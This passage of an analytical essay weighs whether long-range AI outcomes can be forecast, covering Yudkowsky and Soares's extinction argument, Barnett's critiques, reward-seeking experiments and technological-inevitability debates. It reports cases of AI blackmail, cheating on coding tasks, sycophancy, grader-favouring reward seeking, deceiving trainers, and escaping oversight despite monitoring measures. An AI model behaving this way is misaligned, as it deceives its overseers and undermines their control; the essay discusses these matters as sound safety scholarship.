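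The simple example also shows a limit to using instrumental convergence for long-range forecasts. Someone who doesn't know the rewards can be 90% sure that the agent will first choose to stay on, but has only a 10% chance of guessing where it will end up. To predict the outcome confidently, the forecaster has to group the end states into broader categories, such as those in which people survive and those in which they don't.

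Yudkowsky and Soares think that very few possible goals would lead an AI to keep people alive. Their argument also depends on how likely training is to produce each goal. Suppose there are 100 possible goals and people survive under only one of them. If all the goals are equally likely, people have a 1% chance of surviving. If training makes that one goal 1,000 times as likely as each of the others, the chance is 91%.

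### Better predictors agree, but better planners may not

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also on the book's website, divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards a chosen outcome. Two excellent predictors with the same information will tend to agree, because their predictions are checked against the same reality. A good AI trained to predict what a webcam will show of the sky may expect blue or grey, but not plaid. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim, however, that all very intelligent AIs would want the same thing.

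Two excellent planners can have completely different goals, like generals on opposite sides of a war. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to make this precise. Roughly, an agent that doesn't waste its resources will act as though it combines probabilities with a utility function, which measures how much better one outcome is than another. Evidence can show that the probabilities are wrong, but not the utility function, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that agents' predictions converge as they become more accurate, while their goals do not.

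Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a reason for alarm. More computing power and data may correct an AI's false beliefs without giving it better goals. This also means that forecasters can't infer a superintelligence's aims from its capabilities alone. Forecasters know Stockfish's aim in advance, but for a superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares claim only to know something that its aims would leave out.

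An AI with strange goals might also want very little. Yudkowsky discusses this possibility in an essay, partly reposted by a forum user called erwgv3g34, on why a superintelligence wouldn't leave the Earth a little sunlight. He acknowledges that the argument depends on some superintelligence trying to use all the sunlight rather than stopping at a few gigawatts. Part of his answer is that a company would consider its AI a failure if it escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody. Presumably the company would then build another. This is a good reason to expect companies to keep making ambitious AIs, but how far the AIs' ambitions would go is still an open question.

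### Whether it would be a two-player game

In May 2024, MIRI announced in its *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI 2024) that it would try to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI. The post started a long argument on the forum LessWrong. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at less than 20%, whereas several people at MIRI seemed to put it at more than 80% if there was no global pause. He called the idea that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points "a cop-out", because intermediate points are usually easier to predict.

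Another commenter asked why Barnett didn't accept the Stockfish example. Barnett replied that it left too much unexplained. He asked why creating AGI would mean playing a zero-sum game against it, and why all the humans would be on one side and all the AIs on the other. He also asked whether the AI would want to win, and what winning would mean, since gaining more resources than people have is very different from killing them all.

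According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that humanity couldn't steer any of these AIs well enough to keep them on its side, and that the AIs could cooperate with one another and leave people out. Kraus thinks alignment, meaning getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend, might be easier than they believe, and might not have to be perfect to stop most AIs from working together against people. If a superintelligence appeared in a world that already had billions of capable AI agents, some of those agents could help people resist it.

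Chess illustrates both views. In a tournament with one human and a hundred strong programs, the human almost certainly won't win, even if the programs are competing with one another. But a beginner who can ask Stockfish for advice will beat a grandmaster. The forecast that humanity would lose therefore depends less on how many AIs there are than on whether any powerful ones would reliably side with humans.

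The outcome also depends on resources. Kraus points out that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that people could make it harder for an AI to use its intelligence to gain power. For example, companies could do more to stop an AI from stealing a copy of itself, laboratories could guard against its making a pathogen, and cheaper AI models could check its messages for signs of a plot. These measures would be like making a stronger chess player start with fewer pieces. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would get around them in ways people hadn't thought of. Players can find out how large a handicap Stockfish can overcome by playing it, but no one knows how large a handicap would be enough to stop a superintelligence.

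In the same discussion, several people who share many of MIRI's worries disagreed about whether an AI that took over would kill everyone or might keep some people, perhaps only as stored brain scans. They were more confident that humanity would lose control than about what would happen to people afterwards.

### Climate, chemistry and the years in between

In response to the "cop-out" charge, a commenter pointed out that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months from now. Someone replied that this compares an average with a single state, and that a closer parallel would be claiming that the climate of 2100 is easier to predict than the climate of 2040.

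The first commenter suggested that a distant forecast could sometimes be more reliable than a near one. Suppose the Gulf Stream, an Atlantic current that carries warm water north, will collapse at an unknown time before 2095, most likely around mid-century. A forecaster could then be more than 95% sure that it will be gone in 2100, but only about 60% sure that it will still be there in 2040. The commenter's other examples were a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute, which is almost certain to decay within an hour although nobody can say when, and a chemical reaction, whose final products can be easy to predict while the unstable substances that form along the way are hard even to observe.

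Barnett granted the chemistry example. Chemists have strong evidence and theory showing that a reaction will reach equilibrium, and they can calculate the most stable mixture from the measured energies of the substances without knowing the route the reaction takes. But he had yet to see a compelling argument that AGI leads to a particular equilibrium that hardly depends on how people develop it. Even with such an argument, he added, it would take more evidence to show that everyone would be dead in that equilibrium.

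The same objection applies to the Gulf Stream and the atom. Both examples assume that the event will happen, but the two sides disagree about whether disaster would follow superintelligence.

Another commenter in the MIRI discussion argued that a good theory of how things will end should usually predict something about the years before then, though it doesn't have to predict everything. A forecast of the climate in 2100 doesn't include tomorrow's weather, but it almost always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and would look suspicious without them. Similarly, people who predicted that COVID-19 would infect millions within five months also had some idea of how many it would infect within two.

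Another commenter objected that Leonardo da Vinci expected people to fly because birds can, and his expectation didn't depend on the details of any flying machine. The commenter argued that human brains likewise show that intelligence is physically possible, and that it would be strange if they had reached its upper limit. Barnett replied that he was objecting to the claim that disaster was more than 80% likely this century without a pause, and that he didn't dispute that superintelligence is possible or that it could be dangerous.

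Da Vinci's kind of reasoning is good support for step one. Birds had already proved that flight was possible, so the argument needs no forecasts for the years in between. But knowing that a machine can fly isn't enough to predict where its pilot will go, so the steps about an AI's goals and about who would win need a different kind of evidence.

### Whether the theory is falsifiable

Barnett also complained in 2024 that MIRI's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the disaster, which made their theory seem unfalsifiable. Turner, who had proved the theorems about power-seeking and writes on LessWrong as TurnTrout, partly disagreed. He pointed out that if MIRI had become more confident because of something it observed, observing the opposite should have made it less confident, so the theory must have been testable. He said that people sympathetic to MIRI tended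 to deny this.

One reply was that people can also become more confident by thinking, as mathematicians do when they find a proof. Turner agreed and said he had meant confidence from observation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his detailed AI forecasts, argued that one can't call a theory unfalsifiable by itself. One can only say that two theories make the same predictions, at least up to a certain date, so evidence can't favor either one before then. Barnett didn't consider Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo answered that his views were similar to MIRI's but less extreme. So someone who broadly shares MIRI's expectations can also make near-term forecasts.

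In November 2025, Barnett returned to the subject in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written with Erdil and Besiroglu, his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They accept that Yudkowsky and Soares can't be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a claim about what happens to AIs trained with today's methods, so Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu think it should also make predictions about today's AIs. If it makes predictions only about superintelligence, they say, nobody can test them in time.

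On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from current models, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update. They say this is what one would expect if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviors are rare and that people do all of them, so they fit human drives better than alien ones.

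Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour because they think training would make an AI act friendly whatever its real goals were. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would cast suspicion on anyone. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but this isn't a plausible explanation without specific evidence of a plot.

Bad behaviour can be stronger evidence than good behaviour, but good behaviour must also count as evidence. Suppose one theory predicts seriously bad behaviour in 10% of tests, a rival predicts it in 2%, and we start out thinking them equally likely. One bad result raises the first theory's probability from 50% to 83%, while one good result lowers it only to 48%. But 20 good results lower it to 15% if the tests are independent. Someone who expects an AI to hide its goals would say that they aren't independent,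 because the same deception could explain all 20 results.

Some readers defended the book when the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that the behaviours people worry about may not appear until AIs are very capable, so a logical argument can be sound before there is any evidence. For instance, if a person can describe how an AI might deceive the people training it, there is reason to worry that a future AI could do the same. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only experiments count. But it only supports taking the possibility seriously, while Yudkowsky and Soares claim near certainty.

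Another reader thought it mattered little whether the drives were alien or human, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous. That seems right about the danger, but people have much more experience predicting selfish humans than alien minds.

Duncan Sabien, a writer who shares the book's position, says that MIRI has been making successful predictions about AIs at the current level for years. Sabien's examples are unintended drives, deception, hacking and the breakdown of proxies (measurable stand-ins for what developers want). These cases support step three against anyone who expected training to work smoothly. They don't help much in the dispute with Mechanize, whose founders also consider flattery and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) plausible future risks. The two sides disagree about whether such faults will eventually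 lead to extinction.

### Whether evidence from weaker AIs carries over

This dispute depends largely on whether we can learn about superintelligence by studying weaker AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it could. Developers can only test their methods before the gap, but the methods have to work on the first try after it. Barnett and colleagues instead expect a middle stage in which AIs, like Microsoft, are too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but not powerful enough to take over the world. They expect developers to be able to find and fix problems during this stage, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

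Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy. If people tried to enslave young dragons, it wouldn't matter much whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because they would all turn on their owners once mature. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows how slow growth would affect dragons, since dragons don't exist.

If the gap is as sharp as Yudkowsky and Soares think, good behaviour today is weak evidence about superintelligence, and so is bad behaviour, including the cases on their list. If the change is more gradual, current AIs are better evidence, and both their faults and the success of attempts to fix them should count.

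In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time its training ends, and it soon escapes. In reality, AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and no disaster of that kind has followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who never offered the story as a prediction and could say that other abilities matter more. But a theory that leaves open which abilities would make an AI dangerous gains no support when AIs acquire a new one without causing a disaster.

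The five steps do suggest some things to look for. If step two is right, AIs trained on longer and harder tasks should be more persistent in getting round obstacles. If step three is right, good behaviour learned in training should keep breaking down in new situations, and making the AIs more capable should not by itself fix this. If step four is right, AIs with unrelated goals should try to gain resources or avoid shutdown when they see a chance. Step five is the hardest to test safely, because a contest for control of the world could happen only once. Researchers can instead hold limited contests in which people defend a computer network against an AI.

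### What reinforcement learning experiments can test

Two studies from 2026 are relevant to the second and third steps. Both concern reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores an AI's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In ordinary use, it is hard to tell whether an AI is trying to help its users or please its grader, because both aims usually lead to the same answer.

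Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a single training run, which included no safety training. They taught each copy that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and observed whose preference it followed. Copies from later in the run favoured the grader's preference more.

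*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during this kind of training. If developers divide training equally between 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them can earn reward in just 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader will score highly can earn it throughout. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same total computing power, will favour strategies that work on every kind of task, such as seeking reward.

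If they are right, training acts somewhat like a forcing. It may be hard to predict what an AI will learn from any single task but easier to predict which way long and varied training will push it. That would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an AI can end up with goals its developers didn't intend, but it would count against their claim that an advanced AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict". It would also count against any argument that treats all possible goals as equally likely.

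The o3 result comes from one training run, and developers normally do use safety training, which might weaken or reverse the trend. Siding with a grader is also different from trying to gain power. An AI that seeks reward might do both, since controlling the grader would be one way to get high scores, or it might just do whatever its grader asked. Knowing what an AI wants also isn't enough to predict whether it would win a conflict with humanity, so step five is no more certain than before.

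### Finding events that should change long-range forecasts

Asking forecasters what would change their minds is a more general way to connect long-range forecasts with earlier events. In *Conditional Trees*, written for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and other threats to humanity, and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, then named earlier events that would substantially change that estimate. They had to consider each event at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had already happened.

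The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how they would change their long-range forecast if it did or didn't happen. From these estimates, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster should expect to learn from the answer.

A dramatic event can still have little value of this kind. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of extinction is 10%. One event has a 20% chance of happening, and the forecaster would raise the estimate to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Learning whether it happens moves the forecast by eight percentage points on average. Another event would raise the estimate to 60% but has only a 1% chance of happening. Learning whether it happens moves the forecast by just one point on average, because it almost certainly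 won't happen.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. These were the best questions of each kind, with their value as a percentage of the maximum possible:

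| Event | Source of question | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or property, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Success in aligning superintelligence | Forecasting websites | 0.28% |
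| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | Forecasting websites | 0.27% |

The question about a power-seeking AI almost directly tests step four. It counts as a yes if developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, because it has done something like taking control of financial accounts or breaking into important systems. The question about rights and property is similarly exact. It counts as a yes if, for example, AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

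Even the best question in the table provides only about 6% of the maximum, so the forecasters didn't expect to learn much about extinction by 2100 from any single event. Perhaps the outcome depends on many separate things, or perhaps nobody has thought of the right question yet. Several events together could be more informative than any one of them. The figures measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will, or should.

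The study was also small, and its participants came from two opposed camps. The experts were very worried about AI, giving extinction a 17% chance on average, while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical. The superforecasters mostly wanted to see whether AI would do concrete harm. The experts also cared about that, but they found questions about whether developers had managed to align AI more informative than the superforecasters did. A failure to align it might therefore worry the experts further but have little effect on the superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once the first answers arrive in 2030, whether people change their forecasts as much as they said they would.

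## Convergence: whether competition and physics fix what gets built

Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast depends on what a superintelligence would want, but other long-range forecasts about AI depend only on familiar human motives. If a technology makes its owners richer or their armies stronger, somebody will build it, and rivals will have to copy it or fall behind. Competition then drives the long-term trend, as carbon dioxide does in the climate.

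According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that technology was heading for a "Singularity", a change so great that human life could not go on as before. He was surer of this outcome than of the process that would cause it, which he said nobody could yet predict and was "not important". Ten years later he added competition to his reasons. He thought whoever built superintelligent machines first would gain so much that people would do anything to be first.

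### Forecasting the social climate

The economist Robin Hanson made an unusually detailed forecast of this type in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society where "ems", copies of human brains running on computers, do most of the work. The political scientist Henry Farrell, reviewing it in Washington Monthly, enjoyed the book but thought it assumed that societies evolve somewhat like species and soon find the most efficient arrangements. Farrell doubted both the speed and the efficiency, writing that societies may find new equilibria, "but haltingly, and in unexpected ways". Companies often come to resemble one another, but this may be because managers copy people like themselves, or because of politics.

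Farrell contrasted Hanson's book with Hannu Rajaniemi's novels, which also feature emulated people. Hanson's emulated people mostly trade in markets, while Rajaniemi's have owners who can reshape and break their minds, which creates a vast hierarchy of exploitation. Farrell thought social science could identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures, but couldn't determine which of those futures would happen.

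In *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Farrell seemed to think people could predict social weather but not social climate. Hanson thought a fundamental change could predictably shift the range of likely outcomes, as carbon emissions do for the climate. He asked whether Farrell really believed that societies were as likely to move away from efficient practices as towards them. He also said that he had made a point prediction with wide uncertainty around it, and suspected that Farrell had overestimated his confidence.

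With that answer, Hanson claims some skill at forecasting but not much certainty. Farrell's objection does little to weaken a claim this modest, but the claim also gives no reason to think that the distant future is more certain than next year. It would be more certain only if the pull towards efficiency were strong compared with the shocks that push societies away from it, and if that pull led to one arrangement rather than to any of several stable ones.

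Hanson's forecast also depends on brain emulation arriving before other kinds of human-level AI, and since 2016 language models have advanced much faster than brain scanning.

### How competition forces people through the door

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described how competition could produce trends that nobody chose. He wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices do. Critics of determinism say that technology only opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A country can ignore a new weapon or machine until a rival gains an advantage from it, and then it must adopt it too or lose resources to the rival.

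Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until they lost the skill. This lasted about 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships that moved upwind without sails, and showed what their cannons could do to the shore. After 15 years of upheaval, a new Japanese government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

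Someone in 1650 who correctly predicted that Japan would eventually have to adopt modern weapons could easily have been wrong about the date by two centuries. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could wait because it was an island and hard to invade. A country on the Asian steppe would have felt the pressure much sooner. Competition is therefore a less steady forcing than carbon dioxide, which spreads through the whole atmosphere and warms every country regardless of its neighbours.

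Electricity followed a similar course. Understanding Society's *Technological inevitability* (2008) cites transmission networks that developed differently in three countries as a case of path dependence, where the outcome depends on which of several possible early events happened. Dafoe mentions that Britain long kept small local power systems, which suited its tradition of local government. The physics of electricity, which never changed, left room for that choice for decades, but around the Second World War the local systems became too expensive and Britain moved towards a national grid.

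Dafoe notes that scholars who study individual decisions tend to conclude that people are in charge, while those who study centuries tend to conclude that people aren't. He compares them to scientists studying the sea. Some explain the ripples by the wind or by stones that people throw in, while another notices that the water level follows the Moon but can't explain how. They can all be right because they are explaining different features of the water.

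### Inventions with more than one inventor

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make a much stronger claim than Hanson or Dafoe. They argue that whatever people choose, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order and way, including AI that can do virtually every job. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom.

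Barnett earlier asked MIRI's supporters for a compelling argument that AGI leads to one particular equilibrium, so it is fair to ask the same of him. He and his co-authors also have a commercial interest in the answer through their automation company, Mechanize, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply.

Their first premise is that people discover technologies rather than choose them. As evidence, they list inventions that several people made at almost the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such multiple discoveries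 were the normal pattern in science, and that only discoveries made once needed explaining. AI now provides examples too. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic published its own model's refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026).

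These cases are good evidence that no particular inventor was necessary. If Bell had taken up another career, people would still have had telephones, probably within the year. The cases are weaker evidence that every useful invention is bound to appear, because they include only things that someone did invent.

Suppose that every possible invention has three independent inventors on average, with the actual number varying by chance (a Poisson distribution). Then 5% of possible inventions have no inventor and never appear, and 84% of those that do appear have more than one. Now suppose instead that half of all possible inventions are fairly obvious, with an average of four inventors, and the other half are obscure, with an average of 0.1. Then 46% never appear, and 85% of those that do have more than one inventor. Because that share is almost the same in both cases, a historian couldn't tell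 them apart by counting multiple discoveries.

Simultaneous inventors also tend to share a starting point. Hall and Héroult had read much the same chemistry and had similar equipment. Luke Drago, an AI entrepreneur who responded to the essay, accepts that when a new technology makes another one possible, many clever people will notice at once. But convergence means that *different* starting points lead to the same outcome, and simultaneous inventions by people who share a starting point can't show that.

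The examples do support a forecast about timing. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe similarly argues that the key ideas in neural networks couldn't have had much effect before computing was cheap enough. They were also unlikely to come much later, because by then any doctoral student could have afforded the experiments. If this is right, a forecaster who can predict the price of a necessary ingredient can narrow down the date of an invention without knowing who will make it.

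### Similar tools in separate societies

Societies that developed in isolation are a better test because their starting points differed. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Barnett and colleagues write, the Aztecs had been developing separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, cities built on rectangular grids, currency, stone monuments, the concept of zero, a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve the problems societies face.

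Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that this list leaves out the wheel. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The Maya built raised roads up to twelve feet wide, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals. Drago doesn't accept that, since people can push a wheelbarrow themselves, and the Incas used llamas as pack animals. A reviewer in American Scientist had put the same puzzle to the writer Kevin Kelly, who also thinks the broad course of technology is inevitable.

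Everyone uses wheels now, which a supporter of the essay could cite in its defense. Drago objects that the wheel reached the Americas from elsewhere, and that adopting a technology isn't the same as inventing it. If no society had invented the wheel, nobody would know that it was missing. Societies can also lose technologies, so having one is not always an absorbing state. Greek craftsmen made a geared device that predicted the movements of the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. Printing and the internet must have made such forgetting much harder.

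The comparison with the Spanish also shows that a list of similarities may be little help in predicting what happens next. A forecaster who knew only the general tendencies could have predicted that both societies would have cities, taxes and temples. But the Aztec empire fell two years after Cortés landed, and its fate depended on differences between the two societies. The Spanish had ocean-going ships, steel, horses and guns, and they brought diseases to which the Aztecs had no immunity.

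The economist Matt Clancy weighs the wider evidence in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* and concludes that path dependence is probably strong but has limits. He thinks policy and accident can greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms tend to appear eventually in some form. His conclusion is consistent with what Barnett and colleagues say about the broad categories, but not with their claim about "roughly the same order".

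### Bans that failed and bans that held

The essay's next premise is that people can't refuse a technology that offers a large advantage. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

Other attempts to restrict a technology lasted much longer. China kept the secret of silk-making from spreading west for centuries, even though silk was very valuable. Many countries that could build nuclear weapons haven't done so, and the world's stockpile is well below its Cold War peak.

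Barnett and colleagues discuss two awkward cases, nuclear power and human cloning. They say the United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because coal, gas and oil did the same job at a similar price. Human cloning has no such substitute, and they concede it looks like a real counterexample. But a clone takes decades to grow up, so the advantage would come slowly, and cloning has been feasible for only about one generation.

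Both explanations are reasonable, but they narrow the claim to technologies that give a quick, overwhelming advantage and have no good substitute. Drago objects that this makes the claim unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that anything people decline to build was not decisive. One could avoid the problem by rating each technology's advantage before finding out whether people built it. Almost anyone would rate advanced AI's advantage as high, so it fits the narrower claim better than cloning does.

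The claim also leaves open how long a ban might last. If a worldwide ban has a half-life of 30 years, the chance that it will have failed by 2100 is about 82%. If its half-life is 200 years, the chance is 23%. "People will build it eventually" is true in both cases, but only the shorter half-life supports a confident forecast about this century.

### Full automation and the society around it

To argue that automation will be complete, Barnett and colleagues compare two ways to clean a room. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be there, but a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms without help. The same reasoning applies to almost any job, so Barnett and colleagues expect companies and countries that keep people in the loop to lose to those that don't.

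Drago thinks tools that help workers could remain competitive for a long time. These tools have many individual customers, who give quick feedback, and they may get cheaper as more people use them, as solar panels did. He wrote this in 2025, when AI agents were unreliable, and argued in part that tools were more useful. That part of his argument is weaker now that agents can do much longer tasks alone.

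Barnett expects some jobs to survive because customers prefer a person, and gives childcare as a possible example. With that exception, the forecast that machines will eventually be able to do nearly all work more cheaply seems the strongest part of his essay. It depends only on continued progress and competition, not on which company builds the machines first.

It leaves open what life would be like afterwards. In an earlier article quoted by Drago, Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. People could still live well on investments, welfare or charity, as Barnett expects, but that would depend on who owned the machines and what governments did. Some oil-rich states share their oil money widely, while in many others the rulers keep most of it.

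Keller, who also believes that technology largely shapes society, makes this point in *Water Above the Ocean*. Keller argues that Britain was always going to lose its empire because it was too small to run one forever, but that its colonies became independent in different ways. America fought a war, Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, and in India hundreds of thousands died and millions lost their homes. Keller adds that an expected outcome may never arrive, just as water doesn't always reach the valley floor. Some stays in mountain lakes, and some ice has been frozen for over a million years.

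### Changing the order, or changing the competition

Even if people will eventually build the same technologies, the order could matter a great deal. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which somebody could have invented before the car. Drago calls for more of this deliberate reordering, known as differential technological development, and cites renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete on price. The example partly supports both sides. Renewables spread widely once they were cheap, as a believer in competition would expect, but the subsidies affected when that happened, and so how much coal people burned in the meantime.

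Dafoe supports work on AI safety but doubts that steering is easy. Anyone who tries it has to find two workable paths and predict the consequences of each. Companies may also do the same work anyway. For example, researchers worried about AI safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dafoe suggests that without them, companies might have developed it about two years later, because they needed it to make useful products.

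Jan Kulveit, who studies how people could gradually lose influence to AI, objects to the assumption that competition will stay as it is. He argues that humanity is not very good at acting together now but has been getting better, and that a civilisation that could act deliberately could choose among technologies. A critic replied that any such change would take 100 to 500 years, while AI is a problem for the next 10 to 50 years.

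The critic may be right about the speed. But Kulveit's point shows that the essay's forecast is conditional, like a forecast about carbon dioxide, because people can reduce the rivalry between countries. Even a temporary agreement could matter if people used the extra time to make AI safer.

Barnett's reply to Kulveit was mainly about whether the outcome would be bad. Kulveit had quoted a 2023 comment in which Barnett described people handing power to AIs whose values then drift, ending in human disempowerment or extinction. At the time, Barnett gave this no more than a 50% chance, mostly because people could use AI to foresee the danger and prevent it. He told Kulveit he still largely agreed with the comment, but he now distinguished a violent takeover from a peaceful transfer of power, which he thought would probably be good or at least neutral. So he too seems to think people's choices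 can affect what happens after automation.

Drago also asks why a company would need to recruit people to bring about something inevitable. Recruiting could still make sense, because new employees could bring automation about sooner even if it would happen anyway. Barnett and colleagues want it sooner because they expect it to cure diseases and make people richer.

### Running history again

Kelly acknowledges in The Technium's *Progression of the Inevitable* that proving a course of events inevitable would require rerunning history and getting the same result. Nobody can rerun a civilisation's history, but researchers have run repeated trials with bacteria and music fans.

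In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. His team has kept them in separate containers of sugary broth ever since, moving them to fresh broth every day, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*. All twelve became better at growing in the broth, and Lenski at first thought they were following much the same path.

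The broth also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved the ability to use it, although each went through billions of mutations, as Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli* reports. By generation 31,500, one population could use it, and that population became larger and more diverse. After 30 years it was still the only one of the twelve that could, according to Leon, D'Alton and colleagues' *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018).

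Competition seems to have caused part of the delay. Leon and colleagues found that the first mutation needed for eating citrate was already slightly useful to the original ancestor. But other mutations improved growth on sugar more, so bacteria with those mutations took over. Strong competition made the common improvement more certain but the rare breakthrough less likely, so competition does not always find the best solution.

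*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) disputes the idea that the ability of *E. coli* to eat citrate is a historical fluke. In earlier experiments, Minnich and Hovde's group gave the bacteria citrate and very little else, and the ability evolved repeatedly, within about 100 generations. Stronger selection pressure can thus make a rare outcome routine.

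The Music Lab experiment ran several copies of the same market. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, and also showed them how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

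The same songs did not win in every world, so quality alone did not decide success. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see the download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that couldn't see the counts.

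In all eight worlds, success was more unequal than in the independent group, with bigger hits and bigger flops. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, which made other people's choices harder to ignore. This made the hits even bigger and the overall pattern more certain, but it also made it even harder to predict which songs would become hits.

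A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested how much false popularity could affect a song's later success. The researchers showed 12,207 participants download counts they had inverted so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run.

Biologists have found the same split between broad and specific features in viruses. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that the viruses' past affected which genetic changes they acquired, but not the traits they ended up with.

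If technology works like this, forecasters can be fairly confident that a few AI companies will be far larger than the rest without knowing which ones, or that machines will do most work without knowing who will own them. These experiments are only rough guides, because downloading a song carries none of the risk of choosing a weapon, where a mistake can end a country's independence. Specific features can also matter more than shared ones. Only one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat citrate, and this changed it more than the improvements all twelve shared.

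## One possible end state or several

Every copy of the Music Lab market produced big hits, but the hits differed from copy to copy. Competition between AI developers could likewise push hard in one direction and still allow several outcomes. A forecaster relying on such a pressure has to ask how many stable outcomes it allows. Meteorologists faced the same question about the climate, and Lorenz's 1975 paper names the possible answers.

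### Lorenz's three cases

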